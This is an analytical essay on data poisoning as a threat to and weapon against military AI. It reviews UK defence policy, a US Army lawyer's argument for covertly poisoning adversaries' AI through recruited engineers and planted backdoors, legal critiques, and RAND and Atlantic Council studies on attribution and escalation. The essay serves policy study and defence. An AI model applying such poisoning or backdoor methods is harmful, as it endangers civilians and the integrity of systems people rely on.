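The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, Britain's general policy on AI in defence, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. The policy covers software that only advises as well as weapons, and it makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the organisation. It applies throughout a system's life, so retrained versions should fall under the same duties as the original. How well it protects against poisoning will depend on whether those officers ask both where a model's data came from and whether the model keeps learning in use.

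### The case for poisoning an adversary's AI

Armed forces could also use poisoning themselves. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. The article appeared in Articles of War, which is published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point.

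He bases the proposal on Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action to influence military conditions abroad while concealing the American role. The president has to approve such an operation in a formal finding, and the government has to notify Congress. An intelligence agency could lead the work with technical help from the Pentagon and begin in peacetime, long before the other side deployed its model.

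Conti thinks recruiting an engineer who works on the adversary's AI would be the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. The engineer could add small distortions over time or plant a backdoor. Conti expects an operation to take much less effort than the adversary would need to find and repair the damage. Suspicion alone could also help the attacker, because commanders who stopped trusting their targeting software might return to slower methods.

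He recognises that a poisoned system could hurt civilians. He says the law of armed conflict does not bind a poisoning operation in peacetime, but that planners should follow its principles anyway by targeting only systems with a military purpose, seeking a concrete military advantage and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also advises against promising that poison will "ensure misidentification", because it can only make errors more likely.

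A planner may not be able to control the effect so precisely, because some backdoors in the experiments also responded to inexact versions of their triggers. If a model learns to treat American launchers as lorries, it may also become worse at telling real lorries from launchers, and its owner could strike a civilian convoy by mistake.

### Mixed data and a gap in the law

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, cites Conti in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) but doesn't answer him point by point. He compares poisoning with older kinds of sabotage. Contaminating the petrol for an armoured vehicle does limited harm to civilians, but military and civilian developers share and reuse data, so poison meant for a targeting system could end up in software that hospitals or aid agencies use. It might also be impossible to remove completely.

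The seriousness of this objection depends on how the poison is delivered. Websites copy one another, as they did with Chinese state media articles, so poisoned pictures on the public web can reach anybody who trains on web data, including companies that supply the US military. An engineer who altered a closed collection of military images would endanger civilians much less, at least until somebody reused the data or the model. White gives no example of poison spreading from a military target to a civilian system, and Conti gives no example of a successful operation.

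White is less worried about poisoning during a war. If a state can reasonably expect the poison to cause injury or damage, the operation may count as an attack, which is subject to the usual duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. But most poisoning would take place before any war, when the law of armed conflict does not apply, and that law does not apply retroactively when the harm appears years later. Human rights law may forbid some operations, but it has limited force outside a state's own territory.

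White and Conti therefore largely agree about the limits of the law of armed conflict. White considers those limits a defect in the law, while Conti thinks they leave room for lawful operations under voluntary restraint. They also examine different questions, as Conti mainly asks whether American officials have authority to act. A presidential finding can settle that only under US law.

White proposes the Martens Clause as a remedy. This 1899 provision holds that people remain under the protection of principles of humanity even where no treaty covers their case. He would ask whether a state could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected system was, and whether the damage could be reversed. These are sensible questions, but White acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, the clause applies only in armed conflict. Even if it applied before armed conflict began, it wouldn't supply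 detailed rules or help identify the attacker.

### Malfunction or attack?

Identifying the attacker matters because a state might otherwise retaliate against the wrong party, or when there was no attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study commissioned by Britain's Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect relations between rival powers. It concludes that the difficulty of telling an attack from an ordinary malfunction creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust.

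A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a targeting system fails badly on one day of a crisis:

P(attack, given failure) = a / (a + m)

Here a is the chance that an attack causes such a failure on a given day, and m is the chance that a malfunction does. For simplicity, we assume that the two never happen on the same day. If m is 1 per cent and a is 0.1 per cent, the probability that an attack caused a given failure is about 9 per cent. A government that already distrusts its rival might put a at 1 per cent, and would then conclude that the same failure was as likely to come from an attack as from a malfunction.

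The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of Conti's proposal that he doesn't discuss. A government that believes its rival secretly poisons military AI has reason to raise its estimate of a, and so to treat its own software faults as hostile acts. Conti does foresee a related problem, that an adversary might blame the United States for civilian deaths the adversary's own system caused.

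RAND also found that adversarial AI techniques might favour attackers over defenders, and that their spread to non-state groups would make attribution harder still. Its most serious warning is that an attack on AI in a conventional system could accidentally disrupt nuclear command, because some communications and command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The country under attack might then think someone was trying to stop it from using its nuclear weapons.

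The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist on *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. The study argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change because NATO could lose some of its ability to see, decide and act once it depends on these systems. It lists poisoned training data alongside stolen weights, blinded sensors and damaged data centres as ways to attack AI, but judges people to be the most vulnerable part.

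This argument applies only partly to poisoning. Intelligence services have always planted false information, and criminals have long tampered with software. But a backdoor learned over millions of correctly functioning training steps leaves no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. Ordinary cyber defence lacks some of the tools needed to detect it, even if the vulnerability is an old one in principle.

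The two studies agree that outsiders may find it hard to tell interference from failure. They differ more on escalation. The Atlantic Council concludes that using AI offensively does not in itself make nuclear use more or less likely, because physical damage, casualties and the choice of target matter more. RAND worries about attacks on AI and accidents in shared command systems. Both could be right, because a government might care little whether AI guided an enemy drone but still panic if its nuclear communications failed.

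Neither study is based on a known case of poisoned military AI. RAND drew its findings from its own scenarios, and its report was peer reviewed. The Atlantic Council used interviews, a private workshop and its own scenarios. Workshop participants ranked responses to an imagined drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear electromagnetic pulse politically unacceptable. Their ranking is some evidence of how they view escalation, but not of how a government would react to a targeting list with hidden errors.

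Older RAND work also gives some reason for caution about attackers' advantage. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from military AI. They found many of them impractical because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the system or would have no workable way to deliver the attack. They did not study poisoning, and most of the experiments on language models came later, but access and knowledge are still obstacles for a poisoner.

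RAND recommends that governments plan how to recognise an attack and recover from it, keep fallback systems, review serious incidents afterwards and set up ways to talk to adversaries in a crisis. Frozen models would make attacks easier to recognise and recover from, because their faults are easier to trace. Convincing a rival that an incident was an error is harder. When a chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, the US might have had to show Beijing the classified intelligence the chatbot had read to prove the mistake.
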